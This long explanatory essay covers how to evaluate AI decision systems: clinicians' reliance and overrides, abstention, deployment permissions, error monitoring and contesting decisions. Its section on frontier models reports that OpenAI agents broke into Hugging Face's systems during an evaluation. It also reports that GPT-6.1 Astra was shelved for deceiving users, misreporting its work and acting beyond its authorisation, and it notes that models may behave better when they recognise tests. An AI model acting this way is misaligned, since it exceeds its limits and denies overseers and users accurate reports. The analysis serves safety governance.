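$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

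The table gives expected results for three clinicians, assuming the system is right as often on the scans they choose as on others of the same kind. The last two columns give the number of lost decisions before it is divided by $\Delta$.

| | Follows system on sharp scans | Follows system on blurred scans | Right decisions | Lost through reliance level | Lost through choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
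| Ideal | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinician A | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 68 | 8 | 0 |
| Clinician B | 40 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 56 | 0 | 20 |
| Clinician C | 50 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 58 | 8 | 10 |

Clinician A trusts the system too much, and a warning about its error rate might help her. The warning would not help clinician B, who follows the system exactly as often as she should but does not know when to do so. Clinicians B and C would both do better if they always followed it.

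Even the ideal decision-maker is wrong 24 times. In an experiment graded by outcome, the 12 errors on sharp scans would count as over-reliance on the system and the 12 on blurred scans as under-reliance, although nobody with the same information could do better.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to earlier experiments, which changed what some of them seemed to show. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Each person and the system did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no further benefit. Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because the explanations made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the system too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came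 from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The system was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and the system did better together than the system alone.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each text appears only once, the data can't show how often the system is right about similar texts. A calculation that treats the recorded answers as the whole truth then assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows things nobody could know. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results, which exaggerates the room for improvement. They also grouped similar cases, which gives a more cautious figure, and report that their conclusions held.

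### Whether people override well

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a detailed experiment on how people override AI advice. In it, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, judged against the opinion of three car experts.

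Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. An override was therefore more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one. Between 61.8% and 66.9% of final decisions were correct, depending on how the advice was presented, and participants as a group would have done better by always following the advice.

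The participants showed some ability to tell wrong advice from right, overriding 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, random overrides would have added three errors for each one they fixed. The participants' overrides added about 2.1. But in a task with two possible answers, overrides have to be right more than half the time to improve accuracy, and theirs were right only 32% of the time.

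Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Mishra and colleagues had hoped that a conflict between the two would prompt people to look more closely, but conflicts made no detectable difference. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, whether or not it was right. In this experiment, the advice was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or conflicted. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign elsewhere, so the participants may have been applying a sensible habit where it didn't work.

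Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that also found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. However, most of this research is weak evidence about professionals at work. Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew. The car buyers had relevant experience, but they received a fixed payment regardless of their answers.

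People seem to do better when they can easily check a system's advice. Fok and Weld describe a task in which a system says whether a maze has a way through. A person can check a bare answer only by solving the maze, but if the system draws the path, she can trace it and reject it if it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results on explanations and find only five in which explanations clearly helped people and systems do better together than either did alone. In all five, the explanation let people check the answer. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, so the hypothesis is promising but not yet well tested.

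Even in the maze example, a user can confirm that a proposed path works, but a faulty path doesn't prove that no good one exists. The screening clinic has a similar problem. If the system marks the spot that led to a flag, a radiologist can look at it, but to check a clearance she has to read the whole scan herself.

### Following more often and deciding better

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that how often people follow advice is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are, although many experiments report it as though more or less of it were better in itself. Suppose a system gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right, and a person follows seven of the ten. All ten of her decisions are correct if the three she rejects are the wrong ones, but only four are correct if she rejects three of the right ones. With the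 same system and the same rate of following, her accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100%.

If she can't tell good advice from bad, follows a share $a$ of it, and the system is right with probability $q$, her expected accuracy is

$$a\,q + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With both at 70%, this is 58%. As long as the system is right more than half the time, each additional piece of advice she follows raises her expected accuracy, but it reaches the system's own accuracy only when she follows everything. To do better than the system, she has to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and she can't override too much. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that no one can beat the system if they follow less than a share $2q - 1$ of its advice, which is 40% for a system that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

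The car buyers followed 69.5% of advice that was 75% accurate, and got about 63.9% of their decisions right. According to the formula, if they had followed the same share of advice without being able to tell correct advice from incorrect, they would have got 59.8% right. If they had chosen as well as possible which advice to follow, they would have got 94.5% right.

Two changes to a system can produce the same improvement in opposite ways. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people using a 70%-accurate system follow half its advice and get half their decisions right. One new explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and the recommendations they reject are all correct. Both explanations raise the accuracy of people's decisions to 60%, but the second group has learned only to comply and would do worse if the system deteriorated.

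Something like this happened in the car experiment. Accuracy was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall advice and 66.9% among those who also saw the separate assessments and explanations. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% vs 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% vs 43.8%). Mishra and colleagues conclude that the results look almost exactly as they would if people had just agreed with the system more. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the richer display improved people's judgement.

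Accuracy also counts every error equally, so the clinic's policy of referring cleared patients with the symptom would look like a failure. Guo and colleagues' framework avoids this because the points awarded for each decision can reflect how much each mistake matters.

### When a clinician and a system disagree

In the screening example, the clinician and the system disagree about a single fact, but many medical disagreements are more complicated. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. A validated system, which the hospital has used for five years and which performs about as well as its doctors, recommends a full dose of an anticoagulant. The drug stops clots from growing but increases the risk of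 bleeding. The patient's doctor, Dr. Parker, would prefer to give no anticoagulant and monitor the patient closely. The medical evidence on small lung clots is mixed, and guidelines allow discretion.

Some writers think Dr. Parker should defer to the system. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens call deferring reasonable when developers have trained and validated a system on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that she has information the system lacks. The patient looks stable and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. But the system can compare the patient with many similar ones and may find patterns that she would miss.

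Others give the human the last word, as many laws and guidelines on oversight do. Pozzi and colleagues point out that these texts rarely specify when someone should override the system. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could overrule a reliable one without breaking the rules. They mention a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system.

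A third proposal, from Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, is to ask a second doctor whenever the system contradicts the first. The two doctors can exchange reasons, which neither can do with the system. But there may not be time for this when a patient has a clot, and the second doctor might propose a treatment that differs from both earlier recommendations.

Pozzi and colleagues don't recommend a single rule. They argue that a disagreement can be useful because it prompts the doctor to think again, and that it doesn't always have to end in choosing one view over the other. For example, Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the system first suggested. They also warn against assuming that a decision is right because doctor and system agree, since both may be wrong.

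This is sensible, but it leaves Dr. Parker with little guidance. The clinic's threshold suggests that she could first ask whether her disagreement with the system is about the risks or about how bad each outcome would be. If the system's estimate of the bleeding risk is 3% and hers is 10% because of the patient's history, she should find out whether the system's estimate already accounts for that history. If the risk estimates agree, the patient's fear of bleeding may still be a good reason to refuse the drug.

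By the same reasoning, a second opinion can help only if the colleague might give an answer that would change the decision. For the cleared patient with the symptom, whose risk is just above the threshold, even mild reassurance would be enough to change it. For a cleared patient without symptoms, the colleague's concern would have to raise the odds of illness more than ninefold. If the colleague has already seen the system's answer, it may influence her, which would make her agreement weaker evidence.

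### Leaving a case undecided

The system or the institution can also abstain, which means giving no automated decision and passing the case on. Abstention makes sense when the loss from passing the case on is smaller than the expected loss from the best available decision.

Suppose a specialist at the screening clinic can read a scan again and, for now, that she never makes a mistake. Each second reading counts as a loss of 0.3, where an unneeded referral counts as 1 and a missed illness as 50. For a patient with disease risk $p$, the expected loss is $50p$ if he is sent home and $1-p$ if he is referred. The clinic should pass the scan to her when both are above 0.3, which is true for any risk between 0.6% and 70%. An average cleared patient, at 0.21%, can still go home, but cleared members of the group whose disease is harder to see, at 0.85%, should get a second reading. Reading all 939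 of their scans again adds a loss of about 282 and prevents 8 missed illnesses, which would have added 400.

The result depends heavily on the specialist. If these patients' disease is also hard for her to see and she finds only 4 of the 8, the second readings save 200 and are no longer worth their cost. An institution that passes its hardest cases to people therefore needs evidence of how well people do on those cases, because their average performance may be misleading.

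In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested abstention in automated job interviews. A weak answer may describe bad practice, or it may just leave out something the employer needed to know. A system that treats an omission as bad practice turns missing information into a judgement about the candidate. Alsayed therefore allowed three results: advance, do not advance, or defer.

He compared four methods on 216 answers held back for a final test. The first gave each answer a numerical score and deferred when the score fell in the middle range. The second looked for positive, negative or insufficient evidence on each criterion. The third also checked that any quotation the system relied on appeared in the answer. The fourth added a stability check using three wordings of each answer. If the wordings meant the same thing, the system had to reach the same firm decision on all three or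 defer on all three.

| Method | Cases decided | Disagreement among decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) |
| Evidence on each criterion | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) |
| With quotation check | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) |
| With stability check as well | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) |

The disagreement rates were measured against provisional reference answers. A language model wrote all the interview answers, and the references came mostly from AI-assisted annotation using the same family of models, without independent human judges. The rates therefore don't measure mistakes about candidates, and the test doesn't show how any of the methods would perform on real applicants.

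The results illustrate that a method can achieve a low disagreement rate by deciding fewer cases. Scoring alone had the lowest rate, but it left 62 answers undecided, compared with 16 for the second method. An employer can't choose between them without knowing how much a deferral costs and how often the person who takes over gets the case right.

A useful abstention rule should also pick out the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. Alsayed's stability check withheld 11 further decisions in the final test, and 10 of them had agreed with the reference. In five sets of three wordings, the system had advanced two and deferred on the third, so the check withheld both good decisions as well. The check did much better on an earlier set of 216 answers, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference. That disagreement rate was about three times the rate among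 all the decisions it examined. With so few cases, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Deferral also affects the candidate. It gives her another chance if a recruiter promptly asks for the missing information, but it has the same effect as a rejection if nobody has time to look at the deferred applications before the job is filled.

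## Permission to deploy and monitoring for errors

Before a clinician can follow or override the screening system, a regulator or the clinic's managers have to permit its use. They decide for thousands of future patients at once, without knowing which results will be wrong. They should expect some errors, and they need a way to find out whether the system makes more than they accepted.

### What a permission covers

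Permission to deploy a system should rest on a claim that evidence can support, such as that anyone without symptoms whom the system clears has less than a 1.96% risk of disease, the level at which the clinic would refer them. "The system is accurate" is too vague. The scope of the permission should match the evidence. It might cover adults without symptoms and the software version and type of scanner used in the study. It might also allow the clinic to send someone home based on a clearance, but not to cancel a test that a doctor ordered for another reason.

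Permission to deploy also needs a standard of evidence, which should rise with the harm that errors could do. Mukundan and colleagues hold that no single accuracy figure is enough in every setting. They would have an assessor justify the required evidence based on how severe the errors are, whom they affect, whether they can be reversed and what alternatives exist. AI developers have adopted graded standards too. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

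Finally, the permission should state what would end it and who can suspend the system. It is best to settle this beforehand, because people who approved a system may be tempted to explain away its errors.

### Comparing the system with current practice

A regulator that required that no ill patient be missed would reject every screening system and leave patients with the clinic's current practice, which also misses people. Suppose a radiologist currently reads every scan, misses 40 of the 200 ill people and wrongly refers 294 of the 9,800 healthy ones. In the table, a missed illness counts as 50 times as bad as an unneeded referral.

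| | Missed illnesses | Unneeded referrals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 40 | 294 | 2,294 |
| System alone | 20 | 490 | 1,490 |
| System, with the radiologist reading some scans | 18 | 470 | 1,370 |

The system halves the number of missed patients but sends 196 more healthy people for an invasive test. It does less harm overall if a missed illness is more than about ten times as bad as an unneeded referral.

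Total harm doesn't show how errors are distributed among patients. The system misses 8 of the 20 ill people in the group whose disease is harder to see on a scan. If the radiologist misses only 6 of them, replacing her would help patients in general but make this group worse off. Under the narrower permission in the last row, she keeps reading this group's scans and the system reads the rest. This has the lowest total harm, though the clinic must pay for her time.

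Mukundan and colleagues also want institutions to compare a system with less intrusive alternatives, and to examine human procedures as closely as the system. Many institutions have never measured how often their staff are wrong, so they may compare a careful estimate of the system's error rate with a guess about their staff's. Doing better than current practice isn't always enough. If the clinic could afford a second radiologist who would find more of the ill patients than the system does, the system's advantage over one radiologist would be a weak reason to choose it.

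### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim they rely on. It covers the types of validity discussed earlier, as well as permitted uses, challenges and withdrawal. The table lists their seven questions with possible answers for the screening clinic.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | A cleared person without symptoms has a risk below 1.96% |
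| Do the observations support that meaning? | Doctors who had not seen the system's output diagnosed every patient in the study |
| What could undermine the inference? | Those doctors may have overlooked the same faint signs as the system |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | The clinic uses the same type of scanner and sees similar patients |
| What reliance is justified? | Staff may send cleared people home if they have no symptoms |
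| Who must answer a challenge? | A named doctor who can examine the evidence and change the decision |
| When must reliance change? | After a new scanner, a new software version or more misses than agreed |

The supplier provides evidence of what the system can do and where it fails. The clinic has to justify using it on its own patients, and an assessor judges whether the evidence supports that use. Mukundan and colleagues want the assessor to be independent when the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or the institution has an incentive to approve the system.

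The assessor can reach four findings, each with its own response. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence for it is too weak, the institution must find better evidence, narrow the use or not rely on the system. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use and requires monitoring. If new evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, the institution suspends the affected use and reconsiders past decisions.

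The clinic could receive several of these findings at once. The assessor might permit clearances for people without symptoms and refuse them for people with symptoms, whom the study didn't include. If staff later found that a software fault had attached some scans to the wrong patients, the clinic would have to stop using the affected clearances and recall those patients.

Mukundan and colleagues don't let an assessor average strong evidence on one question with a serious weakness on another. They also want staff procedures and the software to reflect any limits on use, since staff may never read a warning in a technical manual. An assessor could authorise a controlled trial of a disputed system without letting the institution use it to make decisions against people.

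The proposal is good for finding missing evidence but less helpful for judging how much evidence is enough. Two assessors could accept every answer in the table and still disagree about whether 100 ill patients were too few. Mukundan and colleagues accept that setting the standard involves value judgements. They say researchers still need to test whether assessors would reach consistent findings and whether decisions would improve.

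### The evaluability rule

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a rule for deciding when there is enough evidence. Let $D$ be a decision, such as putting a model into use, and $E$ the available evidence. An institution first chooses a threshold $\tau(D)$, which is higher when mistakes would do more harm. It then gathers evidence, estimates how confident the evidence entitles it to be that the decision is warranted, and applies the rule

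$$\text{take action } D \iff \mathrm{Conf}(D\mid E)>\tau(D)$$

If confidence is too low, the institution can collect more evidence, add safeguards or postpone the decision. Srivastava and Sah call this common shortfall in confidence the "evaluability gap". They want one set of people to produce the evidence, another to verify it and a third to set the threshold.

In Srivastava and Sah's main example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A randomized the system's introduction to allow comparison with earlier care, records when doctors override it, monitors its calibration and keeps records that outsiders can check. Hospital B let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that A can defend using the system with high confidence and B cannot.

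The example shows that identical scores can support a decision to different degrees. But hospital A's records justify using the system only if they show favorable results. If the randomized comparison had shown that patients did no better with the system, A would have less reason than B to use it, despite knowing more.

Srivastava and Sah don't give any thresholds or choose a method for calculating confidence, so the screening clinic would have to supply both. It could define confidence as the probability, given the evidence, that a cleared patient's risk is below the level at which the clinic would refer. If that level is 1.96%, the study of 100 ill patients leaves almost no doubt that the risk is lower, and any sensible threshold gives the same answer.

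If a missed illness is 300 times as bad as an unneeded referral, the level falls to 0.33%, and the system must miss fewer than about 15.5% of ill people. Someone who starts out treating all miss rates as equally likely and then sees the system miss 10 of 100 ill patients should be about 93% confident that it meets this requirement. That is enough to permit the system if the confidence threshold is 90%, but not if it is 95%. The sceptic described earlier would be only 5% confident, while the enthusiast would be more than 99% confident. If the system had instead missed 100 of 1,000 ill patients, all three would be more than 99% confident.

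In close cases, therefore, neither proposal gives an answer until people agree on numbers for how bad each error is, how much earlier evidence should count and how sure they need to be. When the evidence is overwhelming or plainly missing, they need only rough numbers or none at all. For example, an assessor can reject a claim that low retention scores reveal laziness without setting a threshold.

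The meaning of "confidence" is also unclear. Srivastava and Sah describe it as a judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient, like "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial, rather than a probability about the world. But they also require it to be calibrated, which in their example means that decisions made with 95% confidence prove correct about 95% of the time. These descriptions don't fit together well, because a decision can have sufficient evidence and still prove incorrect. The clinic's version avoids the problem by assigning the probability to a claim about the miss rate that can be checked against later data.

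Srivastava and Sah are right to emphasise that evidence ages. As an illustration, they suggest that confidence might fall exponentially:

$$\mathrm{Conf}(t)\approx \mathrm{Conf}_0\,e^{-\lambda (t-t_0)}$$

With an initial confidence of 95%, a threshold of 90% and a decay rate $\lambda$ of 0.1 per year, a system would need a new review after about six and a half months. But this formula eventually takes confidence to zero, while they say elsewhere that it should return to its level with no evidence. If that level is 50% and the gap above it shrinks at the same rate, the review is due after 14 months. They acknowledge that real changes are often sudden, so a fixed schedule of reviews isn't enough. Nobody has yet tested whether institutions that follow the framework make better decisions.

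### European and American rules

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. As passed, it classed AI for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and many medical devices as high-risk. Under Article 9, providers must identify risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions. Neither article gives a figure, so the supplier of the screening system would have to propose one and defend it.

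Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Mukundan and colleagues point out that it also covers assumptions about what the data measure. A provider that documented these assumptions honestly would have had to state that its system for finding patients with complex health needs used spending as a measure of need. Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs, and Article 13 requires information that lets the institution using the system interpret its output.

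Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. They need these powers to correct errors, but won't necessarily use them well. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, car buyers could reject any advice, and most of their overrides were mistakes.

Providers do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

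The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI systems. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for developers who expect to retrain their software often. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

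The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan for changes to an AI device describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes should keep the device within its intended use. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and the original assessment covered.

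Approving a plan in advance is reasonable if the planned tests can distinguish good updates from bad ones. Suppose the plan for the screening system lets the supplier release any new version that detects at least 90 of 100 ill patients. A version whose true sensitivity had fallen to 85% would pass about 10% of the time, and a version whose sensitivity was still 90% would fail about 42% of the time. If the supplier tested five versions with 85% sensitivity, each on new patients, there would be a 41% chance that at least one passed. A useful plan therefore needs a large enough test and a limit on repeated attempts.

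### What later errors show

A single missed patient is weak evidence against the screening system. With a sensitivity of 90%, the first miss comes on average at the tenth ill patient, after about 500 people have been screened. If a clinic withdrew systems after their first miss, it would eventually withdraw every system this good. Staff should still look at the case, because it might reveal a specific fault such as a mislabelled scan.

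Suppose a full follow-up of 10,000 people finds that the system missed 35 of the 200 who were ill, instead of the expected 20. If its true sensitivity were 90%, the probability of at least 35 misses would be

$$\sum_{k=35}^{200}\binom{200}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{200-k}\approx 0.0008$$

This is about one in 1,300, so the clinic should stop telling patients that the system detects 90% of cases.

The result doesn't show that the system has got worse. The clinic's current figure of 82.5% is within the original study's 95% interval, which extended down to about 82%. If sensitivity were the same in the study and the clinic, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The system may have deteriorated, or its result in the study may have been high by chance. If the clinic has no evidence of a change, the best estimate combines both sets of patients, which gives 255 detections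 out of 300, or 85%.

The result also does not show that the permission was unjustified. The managers knew, or should have known, that the true figure might be this low. If they permitted the system because it would be acceptable even at that figure, their reasoning was sound. If they treated 90% as certain, their reasoning was faulty, and it would have been just as faulty if the clinic had found only 20 misses.

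The clinic's next step depends on how harmful a missed illness would be. A cleared patient's risk is now 0.37%. If the limit is 1.96%, the clinic can keep using the system while it looks for the cause. If the limit is 0.33%, it should give cleared patients a further check before sending them home.

The clinic could set an alarm threshold in advance, for example 30 misses among 200 ill patients. A system with a true sensitivity of 90% would reach it about 1.6% of the time, and a system whose sensitivity had fallen to 82.5% would reach it about 85% of the time. Over twelve such rounds, however, the 90% system would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, and the clinic should suspend the system automatically only when the results would make continued use unacceptable.

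The total number of misses can also stay normal while errors shift from one kind of patient to another. Mukundan and colleagues recommend checking whether failures are concentrated in particular groups, who gets selected or excluded, and when staff override the system. A sudden rise in overrides can be a sign of trouble long before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis.

### Errors that nobody sees

These calculations assume that the clinic learns about every missed patient, but some of these patients will move away or go to another hospital when symptoms appear. If the clinic hears about only 40% of its misses, 35 misses will produce about 14 reports. A manager who compares 14 with the expected 20 will think the system is doing better than promised.

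Random follow-up of cleared patients would fix this in principle, but few of them are ill. A random sample of 1,000 cleared patients should include about two ill people if the system misses 20 and about four if it misses 35, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

The clinic could follow up more of the patients whose scans came closest to a flag, then correct for having chosen them more often. If each cleared patient $i$ has a known chance $\pi_i$ of follow-up, the estimated number of misses is

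$$\widehat{M}=\sum_{i\ \text{found ill}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose staff follow up half of the 1,000 cleared patients with the highest scores and a twentieth of the other 8,330. They find seven ill people among the high scorers and one among the rest. The estimated number of ill people among all the cleared patients is $7/0.5+1/0.05=34$. The method is correct on average, but one patient accounts for 20 of the 34, so this estimate is very uncertain.

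Follow-up can also harm patients. The clinic sends cleared people home because the invasive test isn't worth it for them, so it shouldn't order that test just to monitor the software. If there is a regional disease register, the clinic would do better to match its records with that. This takes longer but doesn't put healthy people through a procedure.

When a decision prevents an outcome, there may be no record to check the decision against. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, approves 600 and sees 30 of them default, a default rate of 5% among borrowers. The 400 people it refused might all have repaid, or all have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. Collecting the same kind of records for more years wouldn't narrow this range. If the lender retrains its system only on the people it approved, the new version may repeat the old mistakes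 about everyone else.

A lender can learn more about its errors by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lends to 40 of 400 such applicants and four default, the estimated default rate for the refused group is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. For small loans, it may be reasonable to accept the losses to find out whether the system is turning away good borrowers. A court can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment, so it may have to accept knowing less about its errors.

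Mukundan and colleagues advise institutions in such cases to ask whether the same action would be justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. If it wouldn't be, an institution shouldn't simply adopt the possibility that suits it. They also hold that if the system has a defect, the institution must reconsider all similar cases, not only those of people who complained. Individual appeals can reveal errors that monitoring misses, but they can't replace monitoring, because many people never learn that a decision about them was wrong.

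### Training and releasing frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have no fixed set of cases on which to measure an error rate. Some researchers and developers have proposed using safety cases instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used the method first, and the paper criticises how work on frontier AI has adopted it.

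A developer may need such an argument long before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. An incident in July 2026 showed why training and testing matter. During an internal evaluation, when no customer was using the model, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

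OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts it scores as successful. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

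The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines for how developers train, contain and monitor models. OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, track whether models recognise tests, and set limits that would block a run. It also recommends that developers keep records that nobody can alter and have models attack the barriers meant to contain them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside or outside the company.

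OpenAI's principles for training safety also set out who can stop a run. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes a review by several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom should be able to veto the run. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the people in charge should answer for safety in their performance reviews.

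These measures would make some failures less likely and easier to stop, but listing safeguards doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The blogger thezvi makes a similar criticism in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He calls the full version a good list to aim for but doubts that completing it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible for monitoring, because blocked attempts are evidence of how often the company depends on its safeguards. Counting only successful escapes would leave out that evidence, much as a clinic would leave out evidence if it judged the screening system only by the misses it happened to hear about.

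On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users accurately what it had or hadn't done. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, it also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

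Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "laziness", meaning that it gave up less readily when a task became difficult. But ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes her as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and getting it to persist.

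Customers who didn't get OpenAI's new model could keep using the old one. They lost some persistence on hard tasks but avoided a model that was more likely to mislead them about what it had done. People who delegate long tasks depend on accurate reports because they can't watch every step. The decision therefore looks well supported, even without a precise failure rate for ordinary use, if the tests compared the two models fairly and the difference was too large to be due to chance.

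Outsiders can't easily check either condition. Neither ITPro nor Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) gives the models' scores or the pass mark. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them than in use, so a poor result is usually more informative than a good one. But an unrealistic test could still exaggerate a problem, for instance by leaving it unclear what the model is authorised to do.

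The decision concerned release to the public, and ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate permissions for research, use by employees and wider release, with a safety review before a model advances. In research, where the company is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. The company says it now believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

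This arrangement matches the permission to the evidence available at each stage, but OpenAI both produces the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient. A company under pressure to release a model has reasons to read doubtful results favourably. OpenAI says an internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A veto for senior managers would not be enough to meet Srivastava and Sah's separation of roles or Mukundan and colleagues' call for independent assessment where incentives threaten credibility.

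Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also means nobody will see how it would have behaved with the public. If the tests exaggerated its faults, OpenAI withheld a useful product, and there will be no record of public use to reveal the mistake. Reviewers can still ask whether the tests were fair, whether OpenAI set its standard before seeing the results, and whether it would have applied the same standard to a model it was more eager to sell.

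## Contesting a decision about one person

Monitoring can show that the clinic's system misses about 20 ill people in every 10,000 it screens, but a patient who doubts her all-clear wants to know whether she is one of the people it missed. Someone a bank has refused or a court has labelled high-risk is in a similar position. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether good statistics are ever enough to decide against one person, and several legal systems now give people some right to object to such decisions.

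### When good odds are not enough

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Nobody issued tickets or saw who climbed over the fence. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of admission. There is a 50.1% chance that this spectator didn't pay, and civil courts normally find for a claimant whose case is more likely true than not. Yet most people think the organiser should lose. If these figures were enough, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including 499 against people who had paid.

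Part of the problem remains even when the margin is wider, as another well-known case shows. A bus injures a pedestrian at night and drives off. She can't identify it, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. Lawyers developed the example from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts refused in 1945 to hold a bus company liable merely because the bus was probably one of its own. Now suppose that two companies each run half the buses, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the bus was blue. The probability is again 80%, but most people would let the pedestrian win. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells found that people gave similar probabilities in both kinds of case but were much less willing to hold the company liable on traffic figures alone. Philosophers call this puzzle the proof paradox.

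Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the traffic figures lack a suitable causal link to the accident. If the witness is right, he said "blue" because a blue bus hit the pedestrian. The company's share of the traffic didn't result from the accident, and it doesn't explain why this particular bus was involved.

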